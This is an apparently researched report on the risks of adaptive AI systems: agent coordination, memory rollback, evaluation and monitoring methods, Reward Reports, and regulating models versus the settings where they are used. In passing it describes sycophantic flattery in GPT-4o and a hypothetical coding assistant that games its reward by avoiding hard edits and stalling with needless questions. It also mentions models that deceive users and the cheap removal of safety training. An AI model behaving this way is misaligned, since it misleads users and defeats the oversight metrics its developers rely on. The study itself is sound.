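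The causes varied. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to sixteen. At the clinic, when patients had given their details over several calls and still missed their deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent knew every relevant fact in 80% of cases, but no agent booked the appointment. In the group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading it.

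The remedies also depended on the task. A software check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made no difference to the orders, but a lead agent did help with the computing budget. At the clinic, more detailed instructions raised the separate agents' score to 95%, above the coordinator's, so separate agents do not necessarily do worse. But Paliskara and colleagues caution that a lead or shared instructions may not exist when agents belonging to strangers use the same booking system.

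Agents can also interfere with each other without exchanging messages. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a traffic experiment in which a shared warning pushed AI agents toward the same poor choice, while people's choices varied more. A driver's assistant that reacts sensibly to a congestion warning in a test may cause congestion once thousands of copies receive the same warning.

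### What records and rollback can repair

Engineers have three main tools for undoing such changes. Versioning keeps every past state of the instructions, memory and tools. Provenance records show where each item came from and when. Rollback restores an earlier state. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes versioned logs, rollback and expiry rules for stored data among the basic components of a trustworthy agent.

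These tools work best on instructions, because one operator controls the instructions and can compare versions. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and xAI could test the suspect lines one by one. But the records have to cover everything that reaches the model, and xAI's public history left some of it out.

Memory is harder to repair. In the tablet example, deleting the first note would leave the second, which came from the chatbot's own packing advice. If the system had recorded that the second note depended on the first, it could delete both. If it had also recorded the chatbot's disagreement with the user, it might never have stored the first note without the correction. Restoring the whole memory to its state before the first session would remove both notes, but also everything useful stored since, such as a note about a new allergy. Someone also has to notice the error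 first, and the provider's monitoring may not catch it because the mistake affects one person and each answer looks reasonable given the notes.

Knowing where a note came from does not establish that it is safe to use. Every note in Guo and colleagues' experiments was accurate, and the service agent's records of refunds and high ratings could be accurate too, so a provider could trace each one to its source and find nothing to delete. The remedy in such cases is to change how the model uses its memory. Guo and colleagues reduced harmful answers by adding a step that checks whether personal details are making a harmful request look legitimate. In the team experiments, the fault can lie in how the agents divide the work, even when every agent has the right version of everything.

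Rollback also can't undo effects outside the system. The dentist still has the wrong summary, the company has paid the refunds, and the user may still believe that the tablets are optional. Other people's agents may have stored the error in memory. After a rollback, the old version operates in a world that the newer one has changed. Grok 4 similarly encountered the effects of another version's behavior when it searched for its own surname.

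## How can these risks be found before and after release?

Many of the harms described so far are hard to notice, and each of the methods below misses some of them. Before release, developers can use fixed tests, simulated users and experiments with people. They can then release the system in stages, monitor it in use and collect reports of harm.

| Method | What it can reveal | A harm it would miss |
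|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Bad answers to known prompts | Advice that does damage only when a chatbot repeats it for weeks |
| Simulated users | Failures in long or dangerous conversations | Loss of skill in the person who uses the system |
| Study with participants | Whether the system changes what people think or do | Severe harm to one user in ten thousand |
| Small randomized release | Average effects of a new version in real use | Congestion that starts only when most drivers use the same assistant |
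| Gradual rollout | Obvious faults, before they reach everyone | A decline that takes longer than the rollout |
| Monitoring in use | Trends and unexpected uses | Harm that leaves no trace in the logs, such as a neglected friendship |
| Incident reports | Severe harm that someone recognizes | Small losses spread over millions of people |

### Outputs, interactions and wider effects

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three levels. At the capability level, evaluators test the system itself, mainly its outputs. For misinformation, they measure how often a model states falsehoods. At the level of human interaction, they test whether people believe such falsehoods, which depends on who the people are and whether the product labels generated content. At the level of systemic impact, they study whether millions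 of these conversations weaken trust in shared sources of information, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers.

Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. A colonoscopy tool could mark growths accurately on recorded video while doctors who use it become worse at finding growths unaided. Measuring both the tool's accuracy and the doctors' unaided skill still wouldn't show whether a hospital could offer good examinations during a software outage.

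Evaluators can work on all three levels at once, but before release they have to estimate systemic effects largely from forecasts and from experience with similar technologies. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI available in October 2023 and found few at the upper two levels.

### From single answers to whole conversations

A fixed benchmark gives every version of a model the same prompts, which makes it easy to check whether an update has made something worse. It can also be useful after release. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, recommends listing, for each test, the changes that should prompt a company to rerun it. In one test, the company puts a harmless marked phrase in a private document and a misleading instruction in a public one, then checks that the phrase never appears in an answer, link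 or tool call where it doesn't belong. The company repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the document index or the access rules.

Benchmarks are less suited to harms that develop through repeated use, such as overreliance or unhealthy attachment. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) call these interaction harms, and their paper, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, is one of the main proposals for evaluating them. They object that most safety tests assess one reply to one prompt, treat all users alike, and measure what a model writes but not how it affects people.

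Judging single replies can miss a harmful pattern. Telling a lonely user that staying home tonight is fine is reasonable advice once, but it could do harm if a chatbot repeats it every night for two months. Some behavior also appears only after several exchanges. In a 2025 evaluation that Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues cite, models expressed emotions or claimed a relationship with the user disproportionately in later replies.

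The proposed evaluation starts with a realistic scenario, including the user's goal and how they work with the system. Someone who delegates a whole report to a chatbot faces different risks from someone who asks it for suggestions while writing. The evaluator then states how the model's behavior might affect the user and chooses what to measure, such as changes in beliefs or mood, actions like following the model's advice, or the quality of the finished work. The evaluator also decides whether to use real chat logs, volunteers or simulated users.

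Once an experiment with people has shown that a behavior harms them, developers can check new models for that behavior without the expense of recruiting participants again. With an adaptive system, they would occasionally have to repeat the experiment, because users may come to react to the behavior differently.

Researchers have carried out parts of this program since 2025. One team analyzed millions of ChatGPT conversations and repeatedly surveyed users about their emotional well-being. The three-week experiment with flattering chatbots, described earlier, measured effects on people's social lives. *MHSafeEval* (2026) assesses how harm develops over a whole counseling conversation and classifies failures by the role the chatbot plays as counselor.

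In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators rate how risky a piece of advice is for a particular person, from 1 (negligible risk) to 7 (virtually certain harm). Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets a 7, though the same advice might suit a person with savings. This method would expose some of the targeted harm that doesn't show up in averages, but the evaluators rate the likely effect of the advice without observing what the person does with it.

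### How lifelike are simulated users?

Simulated users are usually language models that play the part of a customer or patient. Researchers can use them to study dangerous situations without endangering anyone, as in the therapy experiment described earlier. The results apply to real users only to the extent that the simulated users behave like them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching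 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

The simulators made the work easier. They tended to give every detail at once, such as a name, an email address and an order number, while a real customer might write only that they needed help with a return. People also complained more when something went wrong. The differences between people and one common simulator were large:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
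|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Language models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 gave it higher ratings for being humanlike and for willingness to use it again, though slightly lower ratings for completing the task. The benchmark's automatic score, which is based on the final state of the company's database, also differed from people's judgments. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. People may be wrong in some of these cases, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the records correctly.

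A better model doesn't reliably simulate users better, and telling it to act more like a person may not help. In a small trial, such instructions made some habits more lifelike but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so real customers may differ from them too. Beyond customer service, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in coding and writing tasks, which narrowed when the researchers combined simulators with complementary behavior.

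Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. This works for measuring an agent's current performance but is less useful for predicting how users will change. A simulated user gets lazier or more dependent only if a researcher programs the change, so the result depends on the researcher's guess.

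### Studies with people

Experiments with volunteers can show that a system causes a change in people, but they are expensive and usually short. Many platforms for running them support only a single session. Researchers also can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a chatbot they expect to be harmful.

A study the size of the three-week experiment would probably miss a rare harm. If none of 1,364 participants were severely harmed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 455.

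### Silent trials and staged releases

Before releasing a model, a hospital can test it in a silent trial, running it on live patient data without showing clinicians its predictions. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, did this at Stanford with 12 models that predict laboratory test results. A model ran whenever a clinician clicked the relevant button in the medical record. The models' performance differed from estimates based on past records, so the researchers recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial.

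A silent trial can expose faulty data connections. It can also show that developers selected their test patients using facts that weren't yet known when the model would have made its predictions. Nobody acts on the predictions during the trial, so the model doesn't affect the outcomes, and the hospital can use them as a baseline for later comparison. But this also means the trial can't show how doctors will respond to the predictions.

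Developers can measure that response with a small randomized release. Corbin and colleagues built their software so that a hospital can show predictions for randomly chosen patients and withhold them for the rest. Technology companies do much the same in A/B tests. The comparison is fair, but the developer still has to choose the right outcome to measure. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o looked good because users liked the flattery.

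A small release can also have too few users to reveal an increase in a rare harm. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a severe harm from one user in 10,000 to two. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 235,000 people in each group and would have to learn of every case. As with social media feeds, a trial that randomizes individuals also misses effects that spread beyond them, such as a school's changes to its exams.

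In a gradual rollout, the developer gives the new version to more and more people and stops if something goes wrong, which limits how many people are exposed to an obvious fault. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to everyone in about a day. A slower rollout would probably have affected fewer people, but it would also have produced fewer complaints per day. The results of a gradual rollout are harder to interpret than those of a randomized release, especially if the first users are volunteers who like new features.

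### Monitoring a system in use

Testing before release often misses failures. Kota reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat in which 42% of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures. About half of those failures reached customers. The survey didn't measure how serious the failures were.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring after release into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects. Interaction with people took up a larger share of the discussion in their workshops than of the published research, which suggests that researchers have neglected it. Participants asked, for instance, how to document changes in users' behavior after they work with a system.

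A full release leaves no comparison group. If users' moods decline in the winter after an update, the provider can't tell whether the update or the season is responsible. A system that acts on a cutoff may provide a natural comparison. Suppose a hospital shows an alert only when a patient's predicted risk is above 30%. Patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, so a clear difference in their outcomes suggests that the alert had an effect. This method works only near the cutoff, and a chatbot that talks to everyone has no cutoff. Its provider could instead keep a small random group on the old version, but would then have to maintain two versions and delay any improvements for that group.

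Many harms also appear late, and some outcomes never reach the provider. The Stanford software can't check a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days have passed. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor can, would release about 144 versions in that time. Unless the company records which version each person used, it won't know which one to investigate.

Monitoring can itself intrude on users. Anthropic's tool Clio protects individuals by summarizing patterns across many conversations, but this hides detail. A summary might show that many people discuss insomnia with a chatbot, but not necessarily that one person has done so every night for three months and has stopped mentioning friends. To find that pattern, the provider would have to follow a person's conversations over time, which is what makes monitoring intrusive. Rao and colleagues also note that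 usage data don't reliably reveal what users intend or how they see the system.

Providers hold most of the data, so outside researchers have less to study. Public collections such as WildChat contain many conversations, but these come from self-selected users and may not be typical. Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold logs that contain personal data, and commercial reasons to withhold other information.

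Even the provider usually has only part of the evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for monitoring: where companies have integrated a model and how much they use it, how people use the resulting applications, and what effects and incidents follow. Different organizations may hold each kind. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) expects developers to track changes in the model while hospitals check that clinical work remains safe, and warns that separate data stores may limit both. For example, a developer might see that a diagnostic tool's accuracy is steady while the hospital sees that doctors are spending less time on each scan. Someone would need both records to realize that patients now depend more heavily on the tool.

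### What a thumbs-down leaves out

Feedback buttons may not solve these problems, because few people use them. Suppose that one chatbot reply in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and that one reply in 1,000 gets a rating, roughly the rate for hearts in Meta's chatbot. A million replies would include 100 harmful ones. If users rate these as rarely as other replies, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 is rated. Pop-up surveys may not help much either, since a participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to answer.

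The design of feedback buttons also affects which harms users can report. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Many of the others let users rate a single text reply, but far fewer accepted feedback on a whole conversation. This is a serious gap because harms from interaction may not be visible in any one reply.

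The researchers, some of them at eBay, also tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users. Each user imagined a problem with an AI feature and tried to report it. Users readily chose the thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed serious, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, looked for customer support or expected to tell the chatbot itself. They saw the thumbs as a rating of quality, so thumbs data may underrepresent the worst problems. Users also disagreed about whether a thumbs-down applied to one answer or to the whole feature.

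Existing feedback forms make some problems harder to report. They always offered categories for performance problems such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content, and these could be hard to find. Reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than giving other feedback. Users in the test generally liked a short list of common problems with a text box for details, and several wanted an "Other" option. The test included only thirteen users of one shopping site, so it can't establish how common these difficulties are, but it is enough to identify flaws that a designer can fix. Even with a better form, users would not report harm they don't recognize or flattery they enjoy.

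### What incident reports can show

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They can reveal rare and severe events that trials are too small to find. But each database has its own criteria, companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and participants in the NIST workshops said that incident collection depends heavily on news coverage. Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how many people used the system.

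Diffuse harm is the hardest to capture. Nobody would report a drop in social satisfaction as slight as the one in the three-week experiment as an incident, even if it happened to millions of people.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined incidents recorded from 2020 to 2026. In 77.1% of them, it found no evidence of the kind of monitoring that the EU's AI Act describes. Some of the companies involved may still have monitored their systems, since a public account of an incident may not mention monitoring. The earliest cases also predate the Act by several years.

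### What a Reward Report records

With so many partial sources of evidence, a developer needs somewhere to record what the system is supposed to achieve, what would count as a warning, and what happened after each change. Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report for this purpose. It has six sections:

1. **System details** name the organization responsible, the dates of use and a contact.
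2. **Optimization intent** explains the goal, the metrics and the known ways in which the system could go wrong.
3. **Institutional interface** covers the people and organizations affected, and how they can contest a decision.
4. **Implementation** describes how the developers calculate the reward, what data they use for retraining and how often they retrain.
5. **Evaluation** gives test results and explains how far they apply to real use.
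6. **System maintenance** sets a schedule for reviewing the report, lists the events that require an earlier review, and keeps a history of changes.

The section on intent separates performance metrics from oversight metrics. Developers include performance metrics in the reward or use them to tune the system. They keep oversight metrics out of the reward and monitor them for problems, and they explain this choice on the form. The separation guards against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or systems optimize for it.

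The more familiar model card describes one model, usually including its intended uses and test results. A developer could publish a new card for every version, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that these cards would not explain why the developers chose an objective, what evidence would make them reconsider it, or how successive updates affected people. The Reward Report covers these points through its update triggers and changelog. An update trigger is an event that requires the developers to review the report, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. The changelog records each update, the reason for it, and what the developers learned since the previous report.

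### An example for a coding assistant

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on live use. Its performance metric is the share of edits that are still in the user's code a day later, and its oversight metric is the share of requests that lead to an edit. The oversight metric starts at 70%, and the company sets an update trigger at 65%. These figures are invented, but the fault resembles one that Cursor found in Composer.

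| Version | Edits that persist | Requests that produce an edit | Persisting edits per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 56 |
| 2 | 82% | 66% | 54 |
| 3 | 84% | 60% | 50 |
| 4 (after a change to the reward) | 81% | 69% | 56 |

Version 3 scores best on the performance metric. But the assistant has improved its score by avoiding difficult edits, and users get fewer useful edits. Version 3 sets off the trigger, so the company stops automatic releases and reviews the report.

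A change in users may have caused the fall in edits. At the start of a university term, for example, many new users might ask for explanations of code instead of changes to it. To test this, the company assigns new requests at random to version 1 or version 3. If version 1 produces edits for 69% of its requests and version 3 for 60%, the change in users explains only one point of the fall from 70%. The engineers then read a sample of conversations and find that version 3 responds with needless questions when a task looks risky.

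The changelog entry for version 4 would record the fall, the comparison, the cause and the change to the reward. It should also include any remedy the company rejected. For instance, the company could have rewarded the assistant for making more edits, but the assistant might then have learned to make trivial ones, and the share of requests with edits would no longer have worked as a warning.

To catch edits that work but have security flaws, the company would need another oversight metric, such as the number of flaws a security specialist finds in a random sample of persisting edits.

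### Adoption and evidence

The published examples of Reward Reports come mainly from the people who invented the format. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection and wrote reports on BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. For BlenderBot 3, they worked with the chatbot's designers and drew on Meta's published material. This work raised useful questions, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto the chatbot's operation. The example shows that outsiders can use the format to find gaps in a company's plans, but not that a company has run a product according to such a report.

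The evidence that documentation reduces harm is indirect. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* found signs of compliance with the AI Act's monitoring provisions in 87.5% of incidents that internal monitoring detected and 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. Much of this difference follows from the definitions, because a company that detects an incident through monitoring must have been monitoring. The study also includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how many harms monitoring or documentation prevented.

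The cases described earlier suggest that a document does little by itself. OpenAI's published principles didn't prevent the sycophantic update, and xAI's published history of Grok's instructions was incomplete. But at Cursor, someone was watching a specific number and had the authority to act on it. A Reward Report could make this more likely by requiring both a number to watch and a response to it. A company with many product teams could test this idea by having a random half keep such reports and comparing how long faults last in each half.

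### Learning from people is not human oversight

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loops through which a system learns from its users' feedback "are not designed to provide oversight". Such a system can still seem to have the "human in the loop" that companies often cite to reassure the public. In early remote-controlled machines, a person received information from sensors and sent back instructions that changed what the machine did. A person who gives feedback for training has no such control over the decision at hand. The paper recommends asking whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect that person is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of the effect.

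They also write that systems which learn interactively from people are far from use in settings with serious consequences. That underestimates current products, since Cursor already retrains a widely used coding model on live feedback, but such use makes their objection more important. A programmer who rejects an edit controls what goes into that program but doesn't know how the rejection will affect the next version of the model and can't stop its release. A chatbot may also be flattering or misleading the person who gives it feedback.

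Putting a person in charge of each decision doesn't guarantee better results either. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decision tasks but better on creative ones. They also tended to do worse where the AI was better than the people, which suggests that people had trouble judging when to overrule it.

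Oversight of an adaptive system has to cover its updates as well as its individual decisions. Cursor's engineers exercised control over updates when they corrected the reward, and users could have some of that control too. One of the update triggers that Gilbert and colleagues suggest is a demand for an audit from a defined group of affected people. This would let users force a review, which thumbs-down ratings cannot guarantee, however many users submit.

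## Should rules apply to the model or to the setting where it is used?

A company can choose to keep a Reward Report or let users demand an audit, but a regulator who wants to require these measures has to decide what triggers the requirement. The trigger could be a property of the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it, or it could be the setting, so that a hospital and a video site face different rules even if both run the same model. The choice is harder for adaptive systems because the model and its use can both change after a regulator has classified them.

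### What only the setting shows

Suppose a clinic, a social media company and a software firm all build products on one language model. A regulator would find different people at risk in each place, and different ways for them to object:

| Setting | Whom it affects | What counts as success | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: the model summarizes records for a doctor | Patients, who may never see the summary | Better health, perhaps months later | The doctor, if there is time to check |
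| Feed: the model ranks posts | Readers, and people who write posts | Disputed: time on the site, informed readers, less hostility | Readers can leave, but can't see what the ranking left out |
| Code editor: the model changes programs | The programmer, and everyone who later uses the program | Code that works and is secure | The programmer, but not the later users |

A model's benchmark score doesn't measure the risks that come from the setting where it is used. The setting also determines which safeguards are practical. A clinic can require a doctor to check each summary the model writes, but nobody could check every reader's feed.

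*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a well-known argument that defenses against misuse belong mainly where the attack arrives, as with email scanners. In its example, a model writes an email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The email may be ordinary office mail or phishing, depending on what the attachment contains, and the model never receives the attachment. A developer could therefore reliably prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails.

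Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as accidents and reward hacking. They also make an exception for people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they write that "studying models makes sense". Sycophancy is closer to that exception than to phishing, because a tester could have caught GPT-4o's flattery without knowing who would use the model or why. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

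*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) extends the case for focusing on settings to the law. When a model has one task, such as scoring job applicants, an evaluator knows what to measure and which inputs to cover, and other evaluators can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so a regulator who targets the model has few criteria to use except technical properties such as its size. These are easy to measure but often predict harm poorly. The paper describes the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

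Companies can also get around technical rules by switching methods. European legislation on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule about the resulting crops would have been harder to avoid.

### Four design choices

Gilbert and colleagues show in their white paper on reinforcement learning that a developer's technical choices can change the setting itself. They tie four such choices to a risk each:

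| Design choice | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: how far ahead the system plans | A recommender plans far enough ahead to consider what keeps video makers on the site, as well as viewers | Inappropriate flow: information passes between groups that would normally keep it apart |
| Rewards | A program rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze goes around the maze instead of through it | Reward hacking |
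| Information left out | A car keeps a standard distance from other road users and ignores where pedestrians are looking | Regulatory capture: the system's sensors come to define the setting, and public agencies adapt to them |
| Several learning agents | Trading programs react to one another, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped out a trillion dollars in market value | Goodhart's law: agents respond to a measure, or to each other, faster than regulators can step in |

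"Regulatory capture" usually means that an agency serves the industry it oversees. Here an agency could lose control without any improper influence, because the system works better when the agency makes changes to suit it.

Rewards can have a similar effect. Gilbert and colleagues ask whether an engineer who trains a robot to wash dishes is designing a dishwasher or teaching a child. A child learns to work in the kitchen as it is, whereas a dishwasher comes with its own definition of a clean dish, and people reorganize the sink and counter around it. Both approaches may produce clean dishes, so testing the result would not show which one the engineer took.

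### How a technical choice becomes a public decision

In the white paper's hypothetical road-traffic case, a company trains self-driving cars to cross a four-way stop. To simplify the task, the engineers let the cars respond only to their distance from other vehicles, so the cars ignore pedestrians' glances, drivers' hand signals and honking. As long as there are few such cars, other people can adjust to them or complain.

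If the fleet grows to cover the whole city, pedestrians can no longer negotiate a crossing by eye contact, because most of the cars don't respond to it. Either the company changes its software, or the city changes its streets and its rules for pedestrians. Gilbert and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then on the board of a self-driving company, who proposed asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that can handle someone on a pogo stick. They compare this to the history of jaywalking, when people came to see pedestrians as a problem for cars, and pedestrians largely gave up the street.

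Setting a system's reward can involve a public decision about how much each group's time should count. Suppose, for example, that an update saves 1,000 passengers 30 seconds each but makes 150 pedestrians wait four minutes longer. Passengers gain 500 minutes in total and pedestrians lose 600. If the reward counts only passengers' time, the update looks like an improvement. The engineers could include pedestrians, but they would have to decide how much a pedestrian's minute is worth. If it counts the same as a passenger's, the update loses 100 minutes. If it counts half as much, the update gains 200. A city makes the same trade-off when it times its traffic lights, but residents can take their objections to elected officials, whereas they have no similar way to influence a company's reward function.

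The fleet can burden the public in other ways. It may wear potholes into the roads its software selects most often, and the city has to repair them. Cars that drive defensively may be safe themselves but disrupt traffic at intersections. Gilbert and colleagues say that the roads in such a city "are being privatized", which goes too far as a description of ownership, since the city could still ban the fleet. But a ban would do more harm once residents depended on the cars, so the city has the most influence before the fleet grows.

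### Antitrust, liability and administrative law

Gilbert and colleagues propose using three existing branches of American law, with Reward Reports as evidence. They match antitrust to regulatory capture, liability to reward hacking, and administrative law to Goodhart's law. They don't suggest a branch for the risk from the time horizon.

Antitrust law limits concentrations of private power. For decades, its main test in the United States has been whether a merger raises prices or lowers quality for consumers. A cheap, popular fleet that made life harder for cyclists might pass that test. Gilbert and colleagues therefore look to older ideas. A fleet that covered more than a certain area could become a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on fair terms. An outside body would then set or oversee its performance targets. The law could also require a public interface that lets regulators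 inspect what the cars sense and check that the software doesn't exclude any group of road users.

Liability law decides who pays for harm. Suppose the fleet learns to exploit the traffic signals in a residential neighborhood, and other drivers suffer delays. Under strict liability, the company would be responsible even though nobody intended this. Under negligence, the people harmed would have to show that the company could have foreseen and prevented it. A Reward Report could help to settle who was at fault:

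- The designers, if they never documented the behavior.
- The city's planners, if they read about the risk and approved the fleet anyway.
- The fleet's managers, if they knew and hid it.

One drawback is that a written warning makes a harm foreseeable, which gives a company a reason not to write one. The reports would probably have to be compulsory to work as evidence.

Administrative law governs how public agencies use their powers and requires them to give reasons for serious decisions. If a company took over a city's traffic lights, it might have to answer freedom of information requests as the city does. Gilbert and colleagues also cite a proposal by legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to hold some private AI systems to the constitutional limits that bind the government. A court would ask whether the system does something that traditionally only government does, whether the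 state pushed the company into doing it, and whether public and private roles have become deeply entwined.

The white paper proposes these uses but does not report that any court has adopted them. The uses suit roads because a city already has authority over its roads and can demand documents before granting access. No similar authority controls access to a model that anyone can download or to a private conversation with a chatbot.

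### What only the developer can control

Some dangers are present wherever a model is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive people would arise during training, and that users would have little ability to detect it. If a model might defraud its own user, it makes little sense to make the user responsible for preventing it.

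Only a model's original developer can correct certain faults. A school that used the flattering GPT-4o could have warned its students, but it couldn't have changed the reward signals that OpenAI used in training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the same difficulty for downstream developers, the companies and individuals who modify someone else's model. Many can reach the model only through an online interface and know little about how its maker trained it. They may weaken its safeguards without noticing, because even training on harmless data can do this.

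Regulators would struggle to supervise downstream developers because there are so many of them. By early 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organizations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Even more people use models without modifying them. By contrast, only a few companies train the largest models. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could identify these companies by tracking the resources they used, and could place the regulatory burden on firms able to bear it.

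Rules about use can also cover more than their drafters intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill on AI in consequential decisions such as hiring. Under the bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

The case for rules on developers is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, and the developer can't reliably monitor it or take it back. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while largely preserving its abilities. A rule that applies only once someone uses the model for a particular purpose comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

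Wang and colleagues prefer rules for settings but accept part of this argument. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions: rules about uses and effects are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A model's ability to help make biological weapons might meet these conditions, but its tendency to worsen a hospital's feedback loop would not, because that harm depends on what the doctors do.

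### Why model rules are hard to write

Rules about models usually apply above a threshold of training compute, the number of mathematical operations used in training. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. This was partly because it computed for longer before each answer, which doesn't count as training.

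If a model keeps learning from its users, a regulator has to decide whether the computing it does in use also counts as training. If it does, a popular small model could eventually exceed the compute threshold just by serving many people, but if it doesn't, a company could make large changes after release without adding to the model's training compute.

A regulator could base a law's scope on the dangerous behavior itself instead of counting operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would then have a reason not to look for that behavior, since finding it would bring them under the law. Written warnings create the same problem in negligence cases.

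Rules on development also have to work across borders. Koonin (2026) distinguishes between regulating the use of AI within a country, which is broadly feasible and already under way, and regulating the development of the most capable systems worldwide, where governments would struggle to verify that others were complying. Rules on use avoid this problem because a country can check compliance itself, for example by inspecting its own hospitals.

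The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. People worried about weapons or deception want rules that apply before release, while people worried about unfair lending or bad medical care focus on the institution that makes the decision. For each harm, a regulator can ask whether the fault would appear in most settings and who can correct it. For example, a police department can filter its own patrol records, but only OpenAI could remove the flattery from GPT-4o.

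### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

It is harder to decide which rules should cover a chatbot that people use as a counselor. Suppose a company offers a general assistant for letters, recipes and homework. Some users start talking to it about grief, marriage and medication, and some of them return every night. No clinic has bought the chatbot, and the company has neither advertised it for therapy nor changed it. Rules for counseling services don't apply, because nobody is offering the chatbot as one. Tests of the model's single replies would miss the effect of a year of nightly conversations.

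A combined approach gives each party the duties it can carry out. The developer tests the model, builds in safeguards and passes on information about its limits. The deployer, the organization that puts the system to use, trains its staff, watches results and handles complaints. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, recommend management-based regulation for both developers and users, in which a regulator requires organizations to actively manage their own risks rather than meet one technical standard for every use. Williams and colleagues would start with duties on the original developer and voluntary guidance for everyone else, then add duties for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

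The division becomes unclear when companies modify each other's work. In American product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective, if combining it with the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in combining them. Wang and colleagues explain that this assumes a court can tell the component from the product. After a company fine-tunes a model, the two can no longer be separated, so a court has to work out who changed what and which change caused the harm.

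In the counselor case, users changed the chatbot's purpose. European law can treat a business that changes a system's purpose as the system's provider, but a provider's duties would not suit an individual user such as a grieving widow. Williams and colleagues' proposals do not cover people who use a model without modifying it.

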